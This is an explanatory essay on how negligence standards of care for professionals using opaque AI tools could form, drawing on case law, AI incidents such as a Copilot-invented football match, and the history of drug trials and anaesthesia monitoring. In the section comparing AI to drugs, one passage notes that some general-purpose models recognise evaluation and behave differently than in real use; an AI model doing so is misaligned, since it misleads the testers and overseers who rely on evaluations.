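# How shared standards of care for using AI tools could form without access to model internals

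## What a standard of care is and what users of an opaque tool cannot see

A standard of care is the level of care that the law, or a profession, expects of a reasonably competent person doing a given task. Surgeons, solicitors and auditors work under one, and courts use it to decide whether someone who caused harm was careless. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the standard harder to set, because most people who use AI tools at work cannot tell how those tools reach their results. Some proposals would therefore base the standard on evidence from outside the tool, such as shared reports of failures, monitoring after release and independent testing.

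West Midlands Police, an English force, relied carelessly on an AI tool in October 2025 while advising a safety group in Birmingham on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. The force gave the group a paper citing an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham United, which Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, had made up. The chief constable first told MPs that the reference came from "social media scraping", then that it came from a Google search, and wrote to correct himself in January 2026. The Home Affairs Committee, in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), accepted that he had not misled MPs on purpose, but concluded that the force "failed to do even basic due diligence". The invented match did not cause the ban, since the group had excluded the fans on 16 October, a week before the paper. The police watchdog, the IOPC,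 said in August 2026 that it was investigating the conduct of the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member over the ban as a whole.

The committee could reach its verdict without examining Copilot's internals. Checking a list of past fixtures would have exposed the error in about a minute. Other errors are harder to catch. A commentary in the Law Gazette describes AI-drafted clauses that look sound but weaken the client's position, and summaries that omit a qualification on which the conclusion depends. Some users also have very little time or means to check. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* includes the case of a sinus operation in Texas in June 2022. The surgeon was using the TruDi Navigation System, which displays the position of instruments inside the patient's head. The company Acclarent had added machine learning to the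 system the year before. The patient had a stroke, and she alleges in a lawsuit that the system "misled and misdirected" the surgeon. Acclarent denies the allegation, and Reuters could not verify it.

### Negligence, and who sets the standard

Negligence is carelessness that harms someone to whom the careless person owed a duty of care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists the usual elements of a claim: the defendant owed the victim a duty, breached it by taking too little care, and thereby caused a real injury. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of it. A claim needs every element, so a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a fine but has not committed the tort. The invented football match would make a weak claim, however careless the paper was, because the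 ban came first and so was not caused by the error.

The standard of care determines how much care is enough to avoid a breach of duty. Courts have set it in two ways, and the difference matters for a new kind of tool.

One way to set a standard of care is to look at what the profession accepts. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient had received electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to give the drugs. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the jury found for the hospital. English courts have since applied the rule to other professions. The rule relies on custom, meaning what members of a profession actually do, but a respectable minority practice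 is enough.

The House of Lords put a limit on this in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* in 1997. A doctor had failed to attend a two-year-old with breathing trouble, and experts disagreed over whether a competent doctor who had come would have put a tube into the child's airway. The hospital won again, but the judges held that expert opinion must withstand logical analysis. A court may reject a practice that fails this test even when respected practitioners defend it, though the judges expected such cases to be rare.

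The other way is for the court to decide for itself what was reasonable. The classic authority is an American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 a gale off the New Jersey coast sank two coal barges under tow. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers, and hardly any tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the tugs' owner. He reasoned that receivers were cheap and reliable, and that a whole trade may be too slow to take up a new device. He treated custom as evidence of what was prudent, but held that the final decision belonged to the court.

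American law uses both approaches. According to Choi, courts generally ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done, but they judge physicians and attorneys by the customs of their field, because experts there so often disagree. Choi thinks custom may suit AI developers too while their methods are still changing. But users, at least, may have no custom to be judged by, because a profession that took up a tool last year may not have settled on one way of using it. An early custom may also be a bad one. If most members of a profession paste AI output into their work unchecked, a court applying *Bolam* alone would come close to excusing them, and only *Bolitho* or the reasoning in *The T.J. Hooper* would let it decide otherwise.

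English lawyers have tried to work out how this applies to AI before the cases arrive. The main text is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026). Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) discusses what it means for medical claims. *Bolam* still applies, and a court will need expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done, an inquiry that the taskforce calls "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A professional might also be negligent for not using AI, as when a radiologist refuses a system that finds tumours well. Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, working from the taskforce's earlier draft, add in *The evolving standard* that professionals with good reasons for not using AI, such as confidentiality or unreliability, should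 think them through at the time, not put them together afterwards.

According to Clyde & Co's report of the statement, a professional who does not understand an AI tool sufficiently will struggle to argue that they used it with reasonable care. How this applies to opaque tools depends largely on what "sufficiently" means. If it meant knowing how the model computes its answers, practically every user would fail, and so would many of the people who build such models. A conscientious user could pass if it means knowing what the tool is for, where it tends to go wrong and how to check it, provided that somebody has gathered that knowledge and passed it on.

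### Why the tool is opaque

A tool is opaque when its users cannot tell how it reaches its results. In 2016, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of this opacity, which need different remedies.

The simplest kind of opacity is trade secrecy, where the maker knows something and will not disclose it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many details of the most capable AI systems are legitimately confidential, and they write that most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. Reuters notes that even the medical device failure reports published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have passages redacted to protect trade secrets. A court order or a confidentiality agreement can give outsiders access to this kind of information.

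Lack of expertise is a fact about the user. A statistician may make good sense of a validation report that means nothing to a ward nurse. Regulators have the same trouble: a former FDA employee told Reuters that some senior regulators "have no idea how these technologies work" and relied on in-house specialists to explain them. Training helps here, or hiring. (The unit that held many of those specialists lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in 2025.)

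Technical complexity remains even when the maker is willing to share everything and the reader is an expert. The expert still cannot say why the model gave one answer rather than another. Most of the difficulties the taskforce lists are of this kind. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports them as the unpredictable relationship between inputs and outputs, the opacity of the reasoning, and the user's limited control over the output.

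### Levels of access, and what the weights do not tell

People who examine AI models distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. Nearly everyone who uses AI at work has this kind of access. White-box access lets a person examine the model's internals: its weights (the numbers set in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while handling a particular input) and its architecture (how these fit together). Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, source code, internal test results and logs of past incidents. An examiner can have white-box access without outside-the-box access, or the reverse, and what each reveals in practice has to be found by experiment.

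An AI tool can remain opaque even to users with white-box access. Some makers of capable models publish the weights for anyone to download, but a hospital that has every number in such a model still can't see how it produces its answers.

The reason lies in how such a model works. A language model turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. In a much simplified form, each layer computes

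h′ = σ(Wh + b)

where h is the list coming in, W and b are weights, σ is a simple fixed function that bends the result, and h′ is the list going out to the next layer. After the last layer the model has a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Whoever holds the weights can see all of W and b and can redo the arithmetic exactly. But no engineer chose those numbers. Training nudged them, over and over, in whatever direction made the model's predictions slightly better. In an ordinary program a wrong result may lead back to a line that somebody wrote; in Copilot there is no line that reads "invent a match with West Ham". A single weight usually plays a small part in a vast number of unrelated outputs. And there are a lot of them: reading the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at one per second would take about 2,200 years. Researchers can trace parts of what happens inside,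 but that is specialist work with partial results, and no solicitor is going to do it before relying on a summary.

Holding the weights does help in a more modest way. The hospital can keep its copy frozen, so it knows the model has not changed since the last test, and it can rerun the same input under the same settings. A customer who uses a model over the internet may not be able to do either.

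### Four jobs for inspection

When people say that a profession cannot judge a tool without looking inside it, they may have any of four jobs in mind.

Inspecting a tool's internals is supposed to predict failures in cases nobody has tried yet. An engineer with the drawings of a bridge can calculate what a load will do before any lorry crosses. No inspection method for AI models is that reliable at present. The FDA scientists who spoke to Reuters described testing a device's model by its behaviour instead. They tried to "break" it by running it through a variety of clinical situations, so the failures they could find depended on which situations they thought of.

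It is also supposed to reveal hidden changes. A tool can keep its name and screen while its software changes. TruDi had been on sale for about three years before it gained machine learning. An FDA recall notice lists two builds of a later update that displayed the tips of certain instruments in the wrong place. The stated reason does not mention machine learning, so the notice is not evidence against the AI. But a surgeon who trusted the device from long experience would have been relying on experience with an earlier version. For AI systems generally, Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or its users' behaviour changes.

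Users may also need an explanation for a single error. Sixteen reports to the FDA claimed that AI-assisted heart monitors made by Medtronic had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all sixteen, that its device had missed only one abnormal event, and that some of the other reports came from problems in displaying the data. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case. The company may well be right, but a cardiologist deciding whether to change her practice has no way to find out.

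The last job is to show who was at fault, which is separate from what caused the error, because a tool can fail without anyone having been careless. Clyde & Co describe how a patient can be harmed when a clinician reasonably relies on a wrong output, yet lose the claim against the clinician because there was no breach of duty. The patient may then turn to the developer, but Britain's product liability statute dates from 1987 and fits pure software badly. Even where the clinician was careless, the patient must show what would probably have happened with proper care, which is difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have output. In CMS's *Who pays when AI causes harm?* (2026), the Law Society's chief executive wants it to be easier to prove what caused an AI harm and who should pay.

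A model's internals may matter a great deal in a case against a developer, but Vandercruyssen and Drawbell expect disputes over a user's fault to depend on records of why the professional chose the tool, what checks followed, and what the client was told about it. *Incident 1436* (2026), the AI Incident Database's entry on the Texas stroke case, cites a motion by the patient's lawyers to obtain evidence from the surgeon, whom they have not sued. Inspecting the software could not supply evidence of what he saw on the screen and did next.

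Three practices might partly make up for users' inability to see inside a tool. Incident sharing means users and makers pool accounts of individual cases in which a tool caused or nearly caused harm, so that others can learn from them. Post-market surveillance is the systematic tracking of a product's performance and harms after its release. Third-party evaluation is testing or auditing by a body that neither makes nor sells the tool.

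Incident reports alone do not amount to surveillance, as the TruDi device illustrates. Reuters counted eight unconfirmed reports to the FDA of malfunctions or injury before the device gained AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Nobody can calculate a rate from these counts because they do not come with the number of operations in which surgeons used the device. The FDA also cautions that such reports alone are not enough to assign blame.

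### How a practice becomes a standard

A practice typically becomes a standard in steps. People notice that the same harm keeps recurring, and somebody finds a precaution that ordinary users can take. A professional body, regulator or other authority adopts it, and then courts, employers or insurers enforce it through damages, discipline or the terms of a policy. Some steps can be skipped. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the court imposed liability for failing to use an available precaution, although no rule required tugs to carry radios. Much of the current advice on AI has only reached the second step. For example, the law firm Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who consult a chatbot record why they used it, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Clinicians can do this without seeing inside the model. Adoption by a professional body would give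 the recommendation more weight, but Vandercruyssen and Drawbell point out that a professional who follows guidance can still lose in court if the guidance itself is illogical.

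## Arguments on whether evidence of performance can replace understanding

Testing, incident reports and monitoring show how well a tool works, but not why. A profession can base a standard of care on them only if good results are reason enough to rely on a tool. Doctors have long faced the question of whether good results are enough, because they use treatments that nobody can fully explain, and much of the debate about opaque AI has taken place in medical ethics. Lawyers face a version of the question that depends on what the user of such a tool could have foreseen.

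### The case for relying on results

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made a much-discussed case for relying on results. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard summarise his argument before opposing it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (2023). London begins with why people want explanations from experts. Structural engineers can give useful explanations because they know nearly all the causes that matter.

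His next premise is that medicine is not like this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize patients' moods for more than half a century, though it is still uncertain why it helps. They prescribe such drugs because trials and experience show a benefit.

The argument that evidence of performance can replace understanding depends mainly on the premise that a good test is more trustworthy than a good explanation when knowledge of causes is patchy. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Researchers also expected beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. In a large trial, the people who took it together with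 a form of vitamin A got more lung cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died.

London concludes that doctors may rely on an opaque algorithm once careful testing has shown it to be accurate, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice". But he sets three conditions, and a vendor who quotes a single accuracy figure meets none of them. Hospitals should use the algorithm only for the task it was tested on, developers should test it on data from varied settings, and researchers should compare it with current practice in trials that measure patient outcomes.

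People who share London's view often add that human judgement is opaque too, since experts tend to make up their reasons afterwards. *AI in Cardiac Imaging* (2020) grants this but points out that a patient can question a doctor and probe the answer. A chatbot will also answer such questions, but its reply is more generated text and may not necessarily describe how it produced the original output.

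Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of knowledge that fits London's conclusion. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer cannot explain how the process works. People trust their eyesight on this basis. Durán and Jongsma apply the idea to algorithms and call the result computational reliabilism. People can gather evidence that an algorithm is reliable without tracing how it produced a particular output. They can check the software against its specification and the real world, test whether small changes in the input disrupt the output, review its past successes and failures, and draw on expert judgement.

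One difficulty is that a tool is reliable only over some range of cases. Suppose testers try an algorithm on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a rare form of the disease. If it errs on 20 of the 50 and on 20 of the other 950, its overall accuracy is 96%, but its accuracy for patients with the rare form is 60%. A doctor who knows only the overall figure is justified in trusting the algorithm for the average patient, but perhaps not for the patient in front of her. Reliabilism can handle this only if the testers report results for each kind of patient.

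Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that a justified belief does not by itself justify acting on it. A doctor may have excellent grounds for believing that an operation would add two years to a patient's life without knowing whether the patient would accept the pain. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list a related worry that several commentators shared, that reliability may be necessary for trust but not sufficient.

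### The asthma case

Both sides cite a pneumonia model that Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) recounts that the model, built to predict which pneumonia patients would die, had learned that those with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, because asthmatics probably sought help sooner and hospitals treated them more aggressively. The researchers noticed it because they had built a model that people could read. If a hospital had used an opaque model with the same pattern to decide whom to send home, it might have sent home the patients who most needed care.

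London replies that the prediction was correct about deaths among patients who receive the usual treatment. The mistake would be using it for a different decision without testing it for that decision. He is right about the mistake, but somebody has to notice it. The model would have passed a check against the hospital's own records, because asthmatics in those records did die less often. A trial of the actual decision might have exposed the problem, at some risk to the asthmatics in the trial. Reading the model was safer and cheaper. So the case is a good reason for somebody to look inside a model where they can, even if the doctor who uses it never does.

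### Explanations after the fact

Many vendors offer a compromise in which the model stays opaque but a separate method produces an explanation of each output. The method may highlight the part of a scan that most influenced the result, show a similar past case, or fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one.

Boris Babic and colleagues criticized this compromise in the journal *Science* in 2021. A second algorithm produces the explanation for the first one's output, and that explanation may not be the real reason for the output. Doctors may then feel that they understand the tool when they don't. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators insist on evidence of safety and effectiveness, including clinical trials where the risk warrants them. Durán and Jongsma similarly hold, according to the commentary *Transparent AI* (2021), that adding an interpretable model to an opaque one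 cannot fully overcome the opacity.

Hatherley and colleagues defend interpretability, yet they agree that explanations after the fact are weak. If software highlights part of a breast scan and classifies the patient as high-risk, a radiologist who disagrees learns which area influenced the result but very little about why she should change her mind. They also distinguish an explanation, which gives the cause of a judgement and is what software makers mostly offer, from a justification, which gives grounds for thinking the judgement is a good one.

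Critics on both sides agree that a professional should not expect a vendor's explanation feature to count for much as proof that she understood the tool. They disagree about what should count instead.

### The case for models people can follow

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Doctors have used readable models for years. For example, the CHADS2 score estimates stroke risk in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. A doctor can add up the score in her head and see at once if someone has entered the wrong age.

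London's argument assumes that readable models are less accurate, but Rudin calls that trade-off a myth. Hatherley and colleagues report her view that simple models do about as well as complex ones when the data come in meaningful columns such as age and blood pressure, as medical data often do. Simple models can even do better over time, because people who can read a model can find and correct faults in the data. Rudin would therefore allow opaque models in high-stakes decisions only after someone has shown that no readable model performs as well.

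A hospital buying a risk score can check whether a simple, readable model would be as accurate, since someone can fit one and compare. There is less evidence that readable models can match opaque ones on images, though Rudin and a co-author cite several studies in which readable designs lost little accuracy. Nobody has built a readable model that can draft or summarise text as a large language model does, so a law firm can only choose between an opaque model and no AI for that work.

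Hatherley and colleagues go further than Rudin and defend readable models even where they are less accurate. Patients benefit from what doctors do with an output, and doctors may ignore a tool they don't understand. The reviews they cite find that people often reject good algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, and that this happens more when the algorithm seems opaque. Some made-up numbers show how the effect could matter. If doctors alone are right in a share d of cases, the tool is right in a share t, and doctors follow it in a share f, then the share of correct decisions is

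f × t + (1 − f) × d

provided that whether they follow it has nothing to do with whether it is right. Let doctors alone be right 80% of the time. An opaque tool that is right 95% of the time, but which they follow in only 40% of cases, brings them to 86%. A readable tool that is right 90% of the time, and which they follow in 80% of cases, brings them to 88%.

Whether real doctors behave like this has to be tested experimentally, and they may also err the other way, by trusting a readable model too much. London worries that people who can read a model will mistake its correlations for causes. Hatherley and colleagues do not rule out opaque tools, but they oppose giving accuracy automatic priority. Accuracy alone doesn't show that patients do better, so tests should evaluate the doctor and the tool together, which is close to what London recommends.

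### Does the lithium comparison work?

One reply to London is that prescribing lithium differs from following an opaque algorithm, even though nobody knows how lithium works. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows why she chose it for this patient. She knows that his moods are unstable, roughly who took part in the trials, and how often the drug helped them. If he is much older than anyone in the trials, she knows the evidence is thin. When an algorithm recommends a treatment, she may not know which facts about the patient influenced the recommendation, or whether his age had any effect.

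A patient who asks why he should take one drug and not another may also get no useful answer. The algorithm may rank treatments by how long patients live, although he would rather suffer less. Patients whose doctors answer their questions are more likely to stick to their treatment, so an explanation can affect the outcome of treatment as well as the patient's dignity.

London's side can answer that lithium should be compared with the algorithm itself. A doctor can look up who took part in the algorithm's trials and how often its advice was right, just as she can look up lithium's trials. If a published test breaks down the results by age and illness, she can see where the evidence is thin. The objection to the lithium comparison therefore applies mainly to tools that lack such tests. It remains stronger where an algorithm chooses among many treatments, because a test may show that the advice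 is good on average but include hardly any patients who received the recommendation she is considering.

Even critics who press this reply allow some uses of opaque tools. A doctor may consult one if she can then confirm its suggestion herself, much as a writer uses a spellchecker. She may also use one, with consent, for a patient so ill that there is little to lose. The first exception covers a lot of ordinary office work, including the football fixture in the Copilot case and the precedents that a chatbot suggests to a solicitor, but not tools designed to detect what the user can't.

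Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed the published arguments on both sides. They found the case against opaque algorithms that act autonomously compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explanations. They also compared such tools to diagnoses of "idiopathic" disease, in which doctors can name a condition but don't know its cause.

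Two further arguments depend on what the explanation is for. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) holds that fair procedure requires explainability when an algorithm helps to allocate scarce medical resources. Someone refused an intensive-care bed can reasonably ask why, and the algorithm's high accuracy does not explain the refusal. Pierce and colleagues, whose work the editorial *Data-intensive medicine and healthcare* summarises, think accuracy is enough to justify everyday clinical decisions about current patients. They think the best reason to want a causal explanation is that it may improve care for future patients.

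### What users can foresee

Selbst argues that negligence law's limit to foreseeable harm causes trouble for people injured by AI tools. He distinguishes tools that copy a human ability from tools that exceed it. If a car's software mistakes a dog for a shadow, anyone watching can see the error. But if a diagnostic tool reports a rare disease that the doctor had not suspected, she has no sound way to tell whether it is right, and if she had one, she would have little need for the tool.

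Selbst therefore argues that the decision that matters is the earlier one to adopt the tool. If that choice was reasonable, a court cannot later call the doctor careless for missing an error that no human could have detected, because that would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault. So a tool might reduce injuries overall while leaving more of the remaining victims without compensation.

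In practice, he argues, the user cannot tell which outputs are wrong. Readable models help only sometimes. A doctor would question a model that linked asthma to surviving pneumonia, because both diseases affect breathing, but if it had linked pneumonia to skin cancer, she would not know what to make of it. He does not claim that existing doctrine fails. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a wrong diagnosis is a foreseeable result of using a diagnostic tool.

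Selbst allows that if people record and share the cases that AI tools get wrong, mysterious errors may become familiar patterns that a reasonable user can be expected to know. He cites a study at Duke University's hospitals in which staff using a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, gradually developed a feel for it. He also sees obstacles, since companies keep failures secret, the same product may behave differently in different places, and the technology changes faster than courts decide cases. To speed up the learning, he suggests a public repository of failures, with tax incentives or legal protection for companies that contribute.

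Events since 2020 partly support his view. What users can foresee depends on what other users have reported, and by 2025 invented references were a well-known fault of language models. Nobody could have predicted that Copilot would invent a match with West Ham, but a user who skipped the check could hardly claim to be surprised.

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) challenges the habit of treating opacity as a natural fact that excuses everyone. The article concerns lawsuits against developers for physical injuries caused by AI agents that carry out tasks with little or no supervision. Engineers who design any system decide what to specify and what to leave out. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, specifies water, beans and coffee, but ignores where the beans come from. Developers of large models specify accuracy and let training find whatever rules achieve it, which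 means giving up the ability to read those rules. Abungu argues that because developers gave this up for performance, they should not be able to defend themselves by citing the resulting unpredictability.

Abungu considers the objection that AI companies spend heavily on making models interpretable, and replies that they do so after building the models, as a repair. Abungu also considers the objection that the whole industry builds models this way, and replies that custom does not settle what is reasonable, the same reasoning the court used against the tug owner in *The T.J. Hooper*. Some American courts dismiss a claim early if the particular accident was unforeseeable. Abungu proposes a fairly modest reform, in which courts would treat physical injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as a foreseeable category, so that the claim would not fail on the question of duty.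 A jury would still decide whether the developer took reasonable care.

The argument is most persuasive where the developer had a readable alternative. Where there was none, the developer had to choose between an opaque product and no product, and a court would have to ask whether releasing it was reasonable at all. The argument also applies less well to users, who did not design the tool. But they or their employers did choose it, and Abungu and Selbst both suggest that much of a user's duty is to choose a tool with adequate evidence that it suits the job at hand.

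### Where the comparison with drugs holds

Whether evidence is adequate depends on how closely an AI tool resembles a drug. Trials can substitute for an explanation of how lithium works because lithium has several features that almost all drugs share, and that people therefore rarely mention.

Results from old trials of a drug such as lithium still apply because tablets sold today contain the same substance. A hospital can keep an AI tool that reads retinal photographs nearly as stable by not updating the software, although its cameras and patients may change. When a vendor updates a general-purpose model, earlier test results may no longer apply. Selbst adds that some tools keep learning from local data after sale, so two hospitals that buy the same product may end up with different tools. Users can partly address these problems by staying on one version where the vendor allows it, or by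 rerunning the same set of test cases after every update.

Regulators approve a drug for stated uses, and doctors who prescribe it for something else know that they are doing so. The retinal tool also has a stated use, but a general-purpose model does not, and good results in summarising leases are weak evidence of how well it will answer a question about drug doses. Selbst wrote in 2020 that every AI product on the market served specified, limited purposes, which is no longer true. A profession could define a stated use itself by naming a task, testing the model on it and treating other uses as untested.

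Drug trials also need an outcome that someone can measure. For the retinal tool, specialists can examine the same eyes and say who has the disease. Selbst points out that personalised treatment advice is harder to assess, because nobody can see how the patient would have done on a different treatment. But no doctor can prove that lithium helped a particular patient either. Trials deal with this by comparing groups, and researchers could compare doctors who have the tool with doctors who don't. A hospital could use the results to decide whether to adopt the tool, but they wouldn't show whether a given piece of advice was wrong, which is what an injured patient needs to show. For a general-purpose model, how easily the outcome can be measured depends on the task. Anyone can count invented citations, but two good lawyers may disagree about whether a memo is sound.

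The comparison is shakier on whether errors are independent, even for the retinal tool. One patient's bad reaction to a drug usually says little about the next patient's, apart from such things as a contaminated batch or a shared genetic trait. An AI model tends to repeat its mistakes wherever the same conditions occur, for example at every clinic with a certain camera. Large tests can then be less informative than they look. If testers take m cases from each site, and errors within a site have correlation ρ, statisticians treat n cases as equivalent to about

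n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 3,000 photographs from ten hospitals and a correlation of only 0.05, the test is worth about 188 independent cases. The margin of error on a measured error rate of 5% rises from about 0.8 percentage points to about 3.1. Testing at more sites helps a good deal more than adding photographs from the same ones. General-purpose models make the problem worse, because one model may underlie products in many professions, including the product that someone uses to check the first one's work.

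Finally, a drug does not act differently because it is in a trial, though patients and doctors may, so trial organisers often hide from them who is getting the real drug. The retinal tool likewise runs the same calculation on a photograph whether a tester or a nurse submits it. But some general-purpose models can recognise that they may be under evaluation, and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use. A larger test of the same kind will not correct for this difference. Testers need cases that the model cannot distinguish from real ones, or records of its behaviour in real use.

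## Case histories from medicine: drugs, anaesthesia and the pulse oximeter

London's case for relying on results assumes that somebody runs the trials, tells doctors what they showed, and notices when patients come to harm anyway. Medicine built most of its system for doing this with drugs after 1960, and the system still has gaps. Anaesthetists wrote rules for their own conduct, which became the standard of care within a few years, although the evidence that the rules saved lives is weaker than their reputation suggests. The pulse oximeter, which the rules made compulsory, turned out to be less accurate for Black patients.

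### Drug trials and labels

From 1938, American law required drug makers to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required them to show that it worked. Thalidomide was a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Many women took it for morning sickness, and it left around 10,000 babies with missing or shortened limbs or other damage. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the company for better evidence of safety.

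The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims, which it defined as evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies. In practice, that usually means trials in which some patients get the drug and others get a dummy pill or an existing treatment. The law did not require an explanation of how the drug works.

The FDA then applied the new test to drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed some of these for decades, and many no doubt believed they had seen the drugs work. This is a reason for caution when professionals vouch for an AI tool from their own experience.

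Trial results reach the doctor through the label, which lists the drug's approved uses, doses and known side effects, and the patients who should not take it. The maker drafts the label and the FDA approves the wording. Doctors may prescribe a drug for other purposes, and often do, but the label gives everyone a common reference for judging those uses. In *Mulder v Parke Davis* (1970), a case about an antibiotic that occasionally stops the bone marrow from making blood cells, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that departing from a maker's clear recommendations is enough to make an initial case of negligence, if medical testimony shows that the departure caused the injury. Most American courts give the label less weight, treating it as one piece of evidence alongside expert testimony on what doctors do. Under either approach, the doctor's duty consists of things she can do, such as checking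 the dose, asking about other medicines or ordering blood tests.

### Reports of side effects

Trials miss rare harms because they include too few people. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of producing no cases. Statisticians' rule of thumb is that when no case turns up among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 3,000 patients that is one in 1,000, which could mean thousands of injuries once millions take the drug.

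In 1961 two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney, separately linked thalidomide to limb defects that most doctors rarely saw. Governments then set up schemes to collect such observations. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, named after the form that doctors filled in, began in 1964, and in 1968 the World Health Organization started pooling reports from ten countries. Doctors need only suspect that a drug caused a reaction to report it.

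Like the reports on the TruDi device, these give no rate, because they lack the denominator, here the number of people who took the drug. Regulators can still compare one drug's reports with another's. Suppose a regulator holds 1,000 reports on drug A, of which 20 name liver failure, and 100,000 reports on all other drugs, of which 200 name it. The proportional reporting ratio is

PRR = (20 / 1,000) ÷ (200 / 100,000) = 2% ÷ 0.2% = 10

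Liver failure's share of reports is therefore ten times as large for drug A as for other drugs. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 16. Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, treated a ratio of 2 or more as a signal worth investigating if there were at least three cases and the result passed a simple test for chance.

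The ratio does not show that drug A makes liver failure ten times as likely. The 20 cases could come from 2,000 patients or from 20 million. Doctors may give drug A to people whose livers are already in poor shape, or a newspaper story may have prompted them to report liver trouble they would otherwise have ignored. The ratio also changes with reports unrelated to the liver. If the makers reformulated drug A to cause less nausea, and its other reports fell from 980 to 480, liver failure would make up 4% of its reports and the ratio would rise to 20 without a single extra case. So a low ratio does not prove that a drug is safe, and a high one is a reason to read the individual reports closely and then run a study that counts patients.

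The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999, shows what such reports tend to miss. Merck meant it to be easier on the stomach than older arthritis drugs. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published in 2000, around 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not rule this out.

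Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004 because of another trial, which tested whether it prevented growths in the bowel. This time the comparison group took a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events occurred in 46 of the 1,287 patients on rofecoxib and 26 of the 1,299 on placebo, which are rates of 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients per year.

A doctor with 50 such patients would therefore have seen about one extra case in three years. She could not have told that case from the heart attacks older people have anyway, so she would have had little reason to suspect the painkiller. Yet rofecoxib sold so widely that it caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, according to a 2005 estimate by David Graham of the FDA and colleagues. Thalidomide caused far fewer injuries, but they were so unusual that a few cases were enough to alarm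 an attentive doctor.

An AI tool could do harm in the same way by making a familiar human mistake slightly more frequent. A lawyer who finds an invented case knows at once that something odd has happened, but a clause missed by an AI tool looks the same as one missed by a person. In 2007 Congress tried to close this gap for drugs by telling the FDA to build a system for searching insurance claims and medical records. Those records include patients who took a drug and came to no harm, so they supply the missing denominator needed to calculate the rate of harm.

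### How anaesthetists wrote their standard

Prescribing norms depend heavily on regulators and manufacturers, but anaesthetists made a standard largely by themselves, by looking at what had gone wrong. Surgeons had used general anaesthetics since 1846, yet in the early 1980s scientists still disagreed about whether the drugs act mainly on the fatty membranes of nerve cells or on the proteins in them. How the drugs work is still not fully understood.

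The profession was worried about lawsuits. John Eichhorn, a Harvard anaesthetist who helped to write the rules, recounts the history in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020). Malpractice claims against American doctors had been growing since the mid-1970s, and in 1982 the ABC network broadcast a programme about anaesthetic disasters called "The Deep Sleep". At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts, which was close to the national pattern.

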